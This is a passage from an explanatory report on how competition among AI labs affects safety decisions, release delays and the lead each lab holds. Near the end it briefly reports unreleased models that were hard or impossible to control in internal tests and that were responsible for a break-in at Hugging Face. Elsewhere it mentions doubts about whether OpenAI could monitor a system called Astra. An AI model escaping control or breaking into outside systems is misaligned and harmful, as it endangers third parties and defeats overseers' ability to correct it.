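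A winner who had made Unsafe moves could lose all their earnings from the race. The researchers set the maximum risk of this at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and multiplied it by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. A winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time in the 60% group therefore had a 30% chance of losing those earnings. Losers faced no such risk, so a player who was behind would face it only if they went on to win. Two players who always chose Unsafe would tie, and in the 90% group each would have a 10% chance of keeping their half of the prize, whereas two who always chose Safe would be certain to keep theirs.

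Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also predicted that a person's general attitude to risk, measured with a separate gamble, would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The results supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups.

The researchers added the 10% group later, and its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. (One caption in the paper reverses the direction of the difference between this group and the 60% group.) But the two groups were not closely comparable. South Africans made up 69% of the players in the 10% group and 23% in the 60% group. Once the researchers adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the difference in Unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant.

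They then looked for other patterns in the choices. The coefficients below come from their fullest analysis and measure changes in the log odds of choosing Unsafe. The last column converts each coefficient into its effect on a player who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe.

| Circumstance | Coefficient | *p*-value | New chance of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival chose Unsafe in the last round, and the player chose Safe | 0.607 | 0.002 | 65% |
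| The player is one step further ahead, and both chose Safe in the last round | −0.296 | 0.048 | 43% |
| The player chose Unsafe in the first round | 0.217 | Below 0.1 | 55% |

The best-supported of these findings is that people copied a rival's risky move. Even so, the preregistered type of analysis, which allows some pairs to be more reckless overall than others, gave a coefficient of only 0.282 (*p* = 0.057).

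The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for the player's first move, and only after both players had chosen Safe. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, and those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

The researchers found all these patterns in exploratory analyses after their predictions had failed, so some may be due to chance. Every participant also played against a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition made people more reckless than they would have been alone.

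Unlike companies, the players had no shareholders, reviewers or reputations to consider, and they risked only their own earnings. A lab may be more reckless than these players because strangers would bear much of the damage, or more careful because its staff don't want to hurt anyone.

Copying can spread caution as well as recklessness. Players whose rival had just chosen Safe were more likely to switch to Safe. Fernández Domingos and Han built a mathematical model of the game with four simple strategies. In the 90% version, the only stable strategy was to start with Safe and then copy the rival. In the 10% and 60% versions, players did better by starting with Unsafe. A cautious first move may therefore be worth copying if careless developers suffer most of the damage they cause. In 2019, several groups followed OpenAI's example by holding back their own copies of GPT-2, but they had little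 to gain by publishing first.

### How the pressure reaches a decision

A lab's investors, engineers, reviewers and executives react differently to a rival's move, and the evidence is stronger for some of these reactions than for others.

| Source of pressure | Documented | Only inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Money and computing power | Labs' high costs and spending commitments | That these costs decided a particular release |
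| Loss of staff | Google's loss of two leading engineers after it refused to release their chatbot | That fear of losing engineers made a lab release sooner |
| Weaker reviewers | Google's pressure on reviewers to approve products faster after ChatGPT | That competition weakened reviewers at OpenAI |
| Rules reread under deadline | Changes to Anthropic's rules shortly before it had to apply them | That the deadline caused those changes |
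| Fear of a less careful rival | Anthropic's and OpenAI's own statements | Whether the fear drives their decisions or only justifies them |

### Money and computing power

In the week OpenAI launched GPT-4o, Fortune (2024) argued that the company had to keep delivering results ahead of rivals like Google because it depended on wealthy investors. This was a journalist's inference, but a reasonable one, since a lab that seems to be falling behind will find it harder to raise money for its next model.

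Anthropic also disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing on 2 November 2026, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion per quarter. This comparison may overstate the burden, because revenue had grown about twelvefold in a year.

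Fixed commitments make a delay more dangerous for a lab. Suppose a lab earns $6 billion a month and has monthly bills of $5 billion that it can't reduce. If a delayed release lowers its revenue by 20%, to $4.8 billion, it goes from a profit of $1 billion a month to a loss of $200 million. With the same drop in revenue, a lab with bills of only $2 billion would still make a profit of $2.8 billion a month.

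This pressure didn't stop Anthropic from pausing the release of new advanced models four weeks after the filing. A shortage of computing power can even lead a lab to hold a model back, as it may have done with Mythos Preview. No public document shows a lab releasing a model against its own safety judgement because it had to pay for chips.

### Staff who leave

Labs compete hard for researchers. Felstead cites a 2025 report that Meta hired one of Apple's AI researchers with a pay package of more than $200 million. A cautious lab risks losing researchers who want the public to use their work. Google lost Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer this way, though their departure didn't end Google's restraint.

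Safety staff may leave for the opposite reason. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI, where they had led the superalignment team, which worked to prevent long-term disasters from advanced AI. OpenAI disbanded the team and said it would spread the work across the company. Leike said publicly that the company should put much more of its effort into preparing for its next models, including their security and social effects. OpenAI replied that it was acceptable for safety work to delay a release, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). That month, it had fitted its main safety tests of GPT-4o into one week.

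More people left in 2026. By mid-August, Axios had counted four recent departures:

- Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there less than a year
- Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems
- Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist and former head of mission alignment
- Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams

Axios didn't report why any of the four left, so their departures aren't evidence that they objected to OpenAI's speed.

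When safety staff leave a lab, fewer people inside it argue for delay. Before then, the risk that they will leave gives executives a reason to listen to them, as it may have done when OpenAI paused some of its training that summer. The lab loses that reason once its cautious staff have gone.

### Reviewers who lose influence

A shortage of time is only one reason reviewers lose influence. Frimpong adds that they may only have the power to advise, or that their responsibilities may overlap with those of lawyers, engineers and product managers, leaving nobody with clear authority to stop a launch. The decline isn't inevitable, because reviewers can regain influence when regulators or the public become more attentive.

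Google's faster reviews after ChatGPT are the best-documented case, because the timing, the internal documents and the staff accounts all point to competition.

There is testimony that reviewers at OpenAI lost influence, but much less evidence linking this to rivals. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what its researchers could publish about risks. He described a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish about them.

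A former senior employee made a related complaint about the reassignment of Aleksander Mądry, who had led OpenAI's preparedness team. The employee said Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with real power, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The employee was anonymous, and it is hard to verify from outside who held real power.

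Miles Brundage, who wrote the 2019 cooperation paper with Askell and Hadfield, also left OpenAI, partly because of restrictions on publishing. He warned that a "zero-sum mentality increases the likelihood of corner-cutting on safety." He was arguing for cooperation with China, so he was describing rivalry between countries, and he gave no example of OpenAI cutting corners.

### The dismissal of three researchers

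The most serious recent dispute over OpenAI's treatment of its safety staff began on 1 October 2026, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dismissed three of them. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

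OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information and broken the trust its work required. The company described a pattern of misconduct with several violations but did not specify them (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

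The researchers disputed this in a four-page letter on 8 October and in separate posts. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. He replied, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said the company had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it.

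Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. The letter said Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. The authors denied leaking concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor Astra, and asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company.

Parts of both accounts could be true. An employee whose job is to give information to an outside investigator can still share something that company policy forbids, and a company can enforce that policy selectively against people it finds inconvenient. OpenAI did not publish a list of the alleged violations, possibly for legal or privacy reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether either happened.

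The dismissals could weaken internal review even if they were justified. The authors wrote that the way OpenAI carried out and communicated them was making other employees afraid to speak. Staff who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, and may have fewer of them. A clear explanation would reduce that fear without requiring OpenAI to tolerate real misconduct.

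None of the published accounts cites pressure from a rival as a reason for the dismissals. Balesni's reference to corporate interests comes closest, but the company could have had other interests, such as avoiding embarrassment over a security failure. Attributing the dismissals to competition would therefore be a guess.

### Rules with more than one reading

A deadline can also change how a lab reads its rules, even if no one lies. Suppose a rule has three defensible interpretations, and each has an independent 40% chance of allowing a particular model's release. A lab that chooses one interpretation before testing the model will allow the release 40% of the time. A lab that tests first and then accepts any interpretation that permits release will allow it 78% of the time (1 minus 0.6 cubed). The pressure to look for another interpretation is greatest when a launch date is close and the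 first interpretation would prevent the launch.

Several decisions could have happened this way. Anthropic changed its security standard and its threshold for automated AI research, in each case shortly before it had to apply them, and Google labeled Bard and Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental.

The dates of these decisions are public, but the discussions behind them mostly aren't. Staff often find a rule's faults only when they try to use it, so an honest correction will also tend to come just before a deadline. The case against Google is stronger for Bard than for Gemini because, in Bard's case, employees described the leaders' reasoning to reporters.

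### The fear of a less careful rival

Even a lab with no interest in money or fame can have a reason to cut its precautions, if doing so lets it finish ahead of a less careful rival. Suppose a lab believes that it has a 90% chance of building a powerful system without a disaster, that its only rival has a 60% chance, and that each is equally likely to finish first. The overall chance of avoiding a disaster is then 75%. If the lab could make sure of finishing first by taking fewer precautions, and this lowered its own chance of avoiding a disaster to 80%, the overall chance would rise from 75% to 80%.

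The argument depends on the lab being right about its rival. If the two are equally careful but each believes the other is less so, both lower their safety to 80% and neither gets ahead. The chance of avoiding a disaster then falls from 90% to 80%.

Labs have stated this fear themselves. Anthropic gave it as a reason for dropping its pause commitment. OpenAI's charter, which Felstead quotes, covers the reverse case, in which a rival's progress is a reason to stop competing. The company promises to stop competing and help if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work before OpenAI does. The promise covers only a rival that OpenAI considers careful, and OpenAI has continued to compete.

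These statements show that the labs use the argument, but an executive who wanted to move quickly for commercial reasons would find it just as useful. Labs are also poor judges of how careful they are. For example, Anthropic's confidence in its safeguards in August 2026 is hard to reconcile with the results of the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos 5.

Better information about rivals could make a lab more careful, depending on what the lab learns. In the race model, a leader that learns a competitor is close behind takes fewer precautions. But if a lab would cut precautions because it distrusts a competitor, it has less reason to cut them when outside inspectors can show that the competitor is careful.

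## Did holding back slow AI, or only change who led?

When a lab gives way to competition, it can argue that its restraint was achieving nothing because someone else would soon have released the same thing. Whether that is true depends mainly on how far ahead the lab was, but also on whether it had stopped its research or only kept the results off the market.

### The lead and the delay

Suppose the leading lab could reach a new level of capability today, and its nearest rival will reach the same level in *L* months. If the leader stops for *D* months, it gets there in month *D* and the rival gets there in month *L*. The frontier moves when the earlier of the two arrives, so

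delay to the frontier = the smaller of *L* and *D*

The leader loses first place if *D* is larger than *L*.

If a lab with a five-month lead stops for two months, it delays the frontier by two months and is still three months ahead. If its lead is only two months and it stops for six, it also delays the frontier by two months, but it ends up four months behind its rival. The last four months of that pause put the lab behind without delaying anyone else.

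This calculation treats the rival's speed as fixed, but rivals copy the leader and may slow down when it does. If the rival in the second example needed four months to catch up without the leader's latest model to learn from, the pause would delay the frontier by four months instead of two.

People disagree about how much the followers depend on copying. American labs have accused Chinese labs of distillation, and after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Chinese labs released no flagship models for at least two months, while American labs were strengthening their defences against distillation. But the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) points out that Moonshot still improved on K3 in October, and that the company credits K3 to its own design changes. This suggests that Moonshot can advance without much copying, but it doesn't show how much faster copying would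 have made it, or whether the defences worked.

A release can also draw money and new companies into the field, which speeds up everyone, so withholding a model may delay later models by more than calculated. But a lab that has paused may resume with more chips and better ideas and make up part of the lost time, which would shorten the delay.

### Three models held back in 2022

Three labs were holding back language models in 2022, and the calculation gives a rough upper limit on what each delay achieved. The starting dates below overstate the length of the delays, since none of the models was a finished product by then.

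| Model | Earliest plausible release | Rival's equivalent | Lab's own release | Greatest possible delay to the public | Lab's position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LaMDA | January 2022 | ChatGPT, 10 months later | Bard, 14 months later | 10 months | 4 months behind |
| Anthropic's first Claude | August 2022 | ChatGPT, 3 months later | More than 6 months later | 3 months | More than 3 months behind |
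| OpenAI's GPT-4 | August 2022 | Claude 3 Opus, 19 months later | 7 months later | 7 months | A year ahead |

OpenAI could delay GPT-4 for seven months without losing its lead because no other lab was close. For about a year after its release, GPT-4 stayed at the top of an index of AI capability that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Bing users got the model five weeks before that release, which made the real delay a little shorter.

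For LaMDA, ten months is almost certainly too high. ChatGPT was a better product, and an early LaMDA might have made as little impression as BlenderBot, a Meta chatbot that flopped in 2022. Kevin Roose recalled that failure in a *New York Times* column that Tony (2023) reprinted in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!*

Amodei believes that withholding Claude gained the world a few months. The most it could have gained is three months, so his estimate requires nearly the whole delay to have slowed AI. Roose's reporting gives a reason to doubt that. In mid-November 2022, OpenAI's executives told staff to release a chatbot within two weeks, partly because some executives feared that rivals would launch one before GPT-4 was ready. Anthropic was holding back privately, so its restraint could not reassure a competitor that didn't know about it. If OpenAI had known that Anthropic and Google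 both meant to wait, it might have kept to its original plan.

### What ChatGPT set off

OpenAI did not expect much from ChatGPT. Its president, Greg Brockman, predicted "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes," according to a *New York Times* article quoted in *Cage match in Valley 2* (2023). The chatbot gained a million users in five days, according to Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world*, and more than 30 million in two months.

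Money and competitors followed quickly. By early February 2023, Microsoft had reached a $10 billion deal with OpenAI, and Anthropic was reportedly in talks to raise $300 million. KrASIA's *ChatGPT rush kicks US-China AI race into higher gear* reported that five large Chinese companies (Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, NetEase and JD.com) announced plans for similar services in the same week that Google announced Bard. The *New York Times* article concluded that Silicon Valley's worries about safety "were not ignored, but they were shunted aside," at least for a time.

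Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure had quadrupled since GPT-4's release. That growth matched Epoch's earlier projection, and ChatGPT did not cause all of it. But the launches of early 2023 came too quickly, and the companies behind them cited ChatGPT too often, to be a coincidence. If the release of a good chatbot set off this rush, the labs that had declined to release one had been delaying it.

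A faster chatbot market doesn't necessarily mean faster progress in AI, though. In January 2023, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models with human feedback, discussed ChatGPT's effect on AI progress in the comments on his post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. One commenter guessed that ChatGPT had added the equivalent of $10 billion to AI investment, which would total $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. Christiano accepted that this was possible, but estimated that an increase of 2% to 5% would bring human-level AI forward by only a week or two. Allowing for other effects, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed human-level AI by one to four weeks.

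The commenter's own estimate was eight to sixteen weeks, because the new money would go more directly into advanced AI than most investment does and there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse. A third participant thought the investment total was badly inflated and suggested about $50 billion for the major companies. The $10 billion would be 20% of that total, which implies an effect of eight to ten weeks if Christiano's conversion scales proportionally. All of these estimates are guesses, and even the highest is under four months. They differ mostly because the participants disagreed about how much was already being spent and where the new money would go.

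### Whether another lab would have released one anyway

Christiano also doubted that ChatGPT had caused the boom in any lasting sense. He thought it had such an impact because the public badly underestimated language models, and that something else, probably GPT-4, would soon have corrected that mistake.

Companies' plans at the time support him. OpenAI had intended to release GPT-4 in early 2023 together with a few chatbots, and the model came out 104 days after ChatGPT. Microsoft was already building it into Bing. Anthropic had a working chatbot, and soon after ChatGPT's launch VentureBeat's *Who will compete with ChatGPT?* listed it first among the contenders. Pichai said in 2025 that Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line."

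Pichai's remark is the weakest piece of this evidence, because he made it almost three years later and a chief executive has an obvious reason to say his company was nearly ready. The other plans existed before anyone knew how popular ChatGPT would be. They suggest that its November release brought the boom forward by three or four months.

This only partly supports the excuse that someone else would have done it. By late 2022 several labs were close, so one more lab holding back could have delayed the public's first good chatbot only briefly. In 2021 far fewer labs could have built one, and Google's refusals probably mattered more. The labs' combined caution seems to have delayed the boom by some months and the underlying research by weeks.

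### Whether a lost lead lasts

Google took about three years to recover. On 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a code red in a memo to staff, The Information reported (summarised in Goldman 2025, *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*). OpenAI moved people and computing power to improving ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including advertising. Altman had already warned staff of "rough vibes" ahead. OpenAI was also counting on raising another $100 billion, so it needed to avoid looking like a company in decline.

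OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo, ending Google's 23 days in first place on Epoch's index. GPT-5.2 scored 153.8 to Gemini 3 Pro's 153.4, a difference well within the margin of error.

Google had not won back the users. In October 2025, Gemini had 650 million monthly users, while ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. These figures understate the gap, because a monthly count includes people who open the app only once a month, most of whom a weekly count would miss. A lab that gives up first place can apparently regain its technical position before it wins back users.

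Anthropic's rise supports the same conclusion. It entered the chatbot market more than three months after OpenAI and never caught up with ChatGPT among ordinary consumers. But by March 2026 it had the highest-rated model in a large public vote, and its revenue in the third quarter of that year was $17 billion. As of late 2026, no company had pulled too far ahead to catch, at least among released models, contrary to what Anthropic had predicted to investors in 2023.

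These two recoveries suggest that a lab can recover from a short delay, but Google and Anthropic are not typical. Google had billions of users, its own chips and a profitable search business to pay for its mistakes. Anthropic had founders who had helped build OpenAI's models, and it raised billions of dollars. Smaller labs that waited and then failed would attract much less attention. Past recoveries would also be a poor guide if AI began to do most AI research, because a lab three months ahead could use its better model to widen its lead.

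### How close the labs are now

The leading labs have been close together for most of the time since early 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place on Epoch's index changed hands 17 times between then and July 2026, and that a model typically kept it for about seven weeks. Since GPT-4, only OpenAI's o1 stayed on top for more than three months.

If seven weeks is a fair estimate of *L*, a leader that stopped for six months would delay the public frontier by seven weeks at most. The estimate is rough because a model can lose first place to a newer one from the same lab, in which case the nearest rival is further behind. In 2023, a six-month pause by OpenAI could have delayed the frontier by the full six months.

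Public votes give a similar result. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a leaderboard where people choose between two models' answers. In March 2026, Anthropic was first with 1,503 points, followed by xAI, Google, and then OpenAI with 1,481. On this kind of scale, a 22-point difference means that people would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53% of the time.

Labs' positions can also change quickly. In mid-June 2026, Google's best score on Epoch's index was lower than a score Anthropic had reached four months earlier. By late October, Google had the top model on Artificial Analysis's ranking.

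Open-weight models set a second limit, since people can get around a closed lab's restrictions once they can download a comparable model. Raschka (2026) measured the gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by finding the first public closed model to reach each open model's score. Barry made a similar comparison for hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Both estimates appear below with two broader ones from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

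| Open-weight models compared | Time behind the best closed models | Date of estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best overall, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | December 2026 | Raschka |
| The best American one, Amazon Ergo | 177 days | December 2026 | Raschka |
| The best available, averaged since January 2026 | 4 months | May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| The best at cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 | Barry |
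| Those that fit on a home graphics card | Up to a year | August 2025 | Epoch AI |

Public tests may overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?* found them four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. A developer may have trained on the public questions, deliberately or not.

For a dangerous ability like hacking, this gap is the time defenders have to prepare. In July, AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch's October figure is at the upper end of AISI's July range, but the two organisations use different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has started growing again. Epoch also reported in October that GLM-5.3 could read public security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users and turn them into working attacks for about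 $1,000 each.

### Models that stay inside the lab

All these gaps are between publicly available models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If so, the true frontier is further ahead, and outsiders can't measure any lab's lead.

A lab that withholds a model but keeps using it has stopped only its sales. In the calculation, *D* might be six months for the public and zero for the lab's own researchers. Suppose the model makes those researchers 25% more productive. In six months of private use they do seven and a half months' work, and the next model arrives sooner than if the lab had neither sold nor used this one. Withholding the model may also slow rivals, because they can't distil it without access. The lab loses revenue, which could eventually slow its research, but for a few months the most likely result is that the lab becomes more capable and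 the public knows less about what the lab has.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that both companies had models far more powerful than those they sold. The Axios report drew on more than two dozen sources, who said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer thought the companies could release them safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

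The companies were already using models they had not released. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. OpenAI used one of its unreleased models on hundreds of mathematics problems. Unreleased models were also responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, so keeping a model from customers does not protect everyone else from it.

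Anthropic made much the same point in its reply to Axios. A spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," that the company's responsibility starts in training, and that it might hold back even at a cost, as it had when it delayed training a recent model. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. That answers only half of the concern, because slower releases would do little about models that OpenAI's own staff cannot control.

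Mills describes some people who see a solution in keeping models internal and giving outsiders the benefits through specific products for business or science. This would reduce misuse by customers, but it would also leave a few companies with abilities that nobody else could examine. Employees told Axios they feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. Of the options under debate, only stopping training would clearly slow frontier AI, and only until the nearest rival caught up.

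### Whether delay stores up progress

Some people argue that holding back does more harm than good, because the delayed progress later arrives all at once. "Overhang" is the usual term for the gap between what AI could already do and what people have so far got it to do. Christiano made a version of this argument about human-feedback training, writing that avoiding the method would lead people to underestimate AI for longer, "slowing progress now but leading to faster and more abrupt change later."

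Suppose capability normally rises by one step a month. Every lab stops for four months while chips and ideas accumulate, and then they all advance at one and a half steps a month until they are back on the original path. The third step comes in month 6 instead of month 3, but the tenth comes only about 20 days late, and by month 12 capability is where it would have been without the pause. During the catch-up, society has to adjust to each new step in two-thirds of the usual time.

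The reaction to ChatGPT is some evidence for this. Roose reports that OpenAI updated an unreleased chatbot based on a model from 2020, and that some employees expected people to find it boring. The public had seen so little of what such models could do that an old one came as a shock. If people had used a limited LaMDA in 2021, they might have adjusted more gradually, and Google might have had less reason to panic.

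In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, the AI safety company Conjecture rejects the argument because, it says, nobody can clearly separate using up an overhang from discovering new capabilities. A researcher who draws out everything an existing model can do, so that the world won't be surprised later, is also making AI more capable now. Conjecture adds that if every safety researcher reasoned this way, their small accelerations would accumulate, and that when progress is exponential, even a slight early push can bring a catastrophe much closer.

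The argument from stored-up progress also assumes that chips and ideas keep accumulating at the same rate during a pause, which is doubtful if the pause is long. Companies buy chips largely because they expect to sell what the chips produce, so without popular products in 2023 they would probably have ordered fewer. Researchers also learn from training and testing large models, so some ideas would not occur to anyone until the work resumed.

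If only one lab pauses, little progress is likely to build up across the field, because its rivals continue to use their own chips and publish their own results. The lab may have a backlog of ideas, as OpenAI may have had when it restarted its large training run in August 2026, but other companies have been giving the public steadily better models in the meantime. Stored-up progress is therefore mainly an objection to a long pause by every leading lab. Even then, four months for defenders to repair their software could be worth having if the tenth step arrives on almost the same date.
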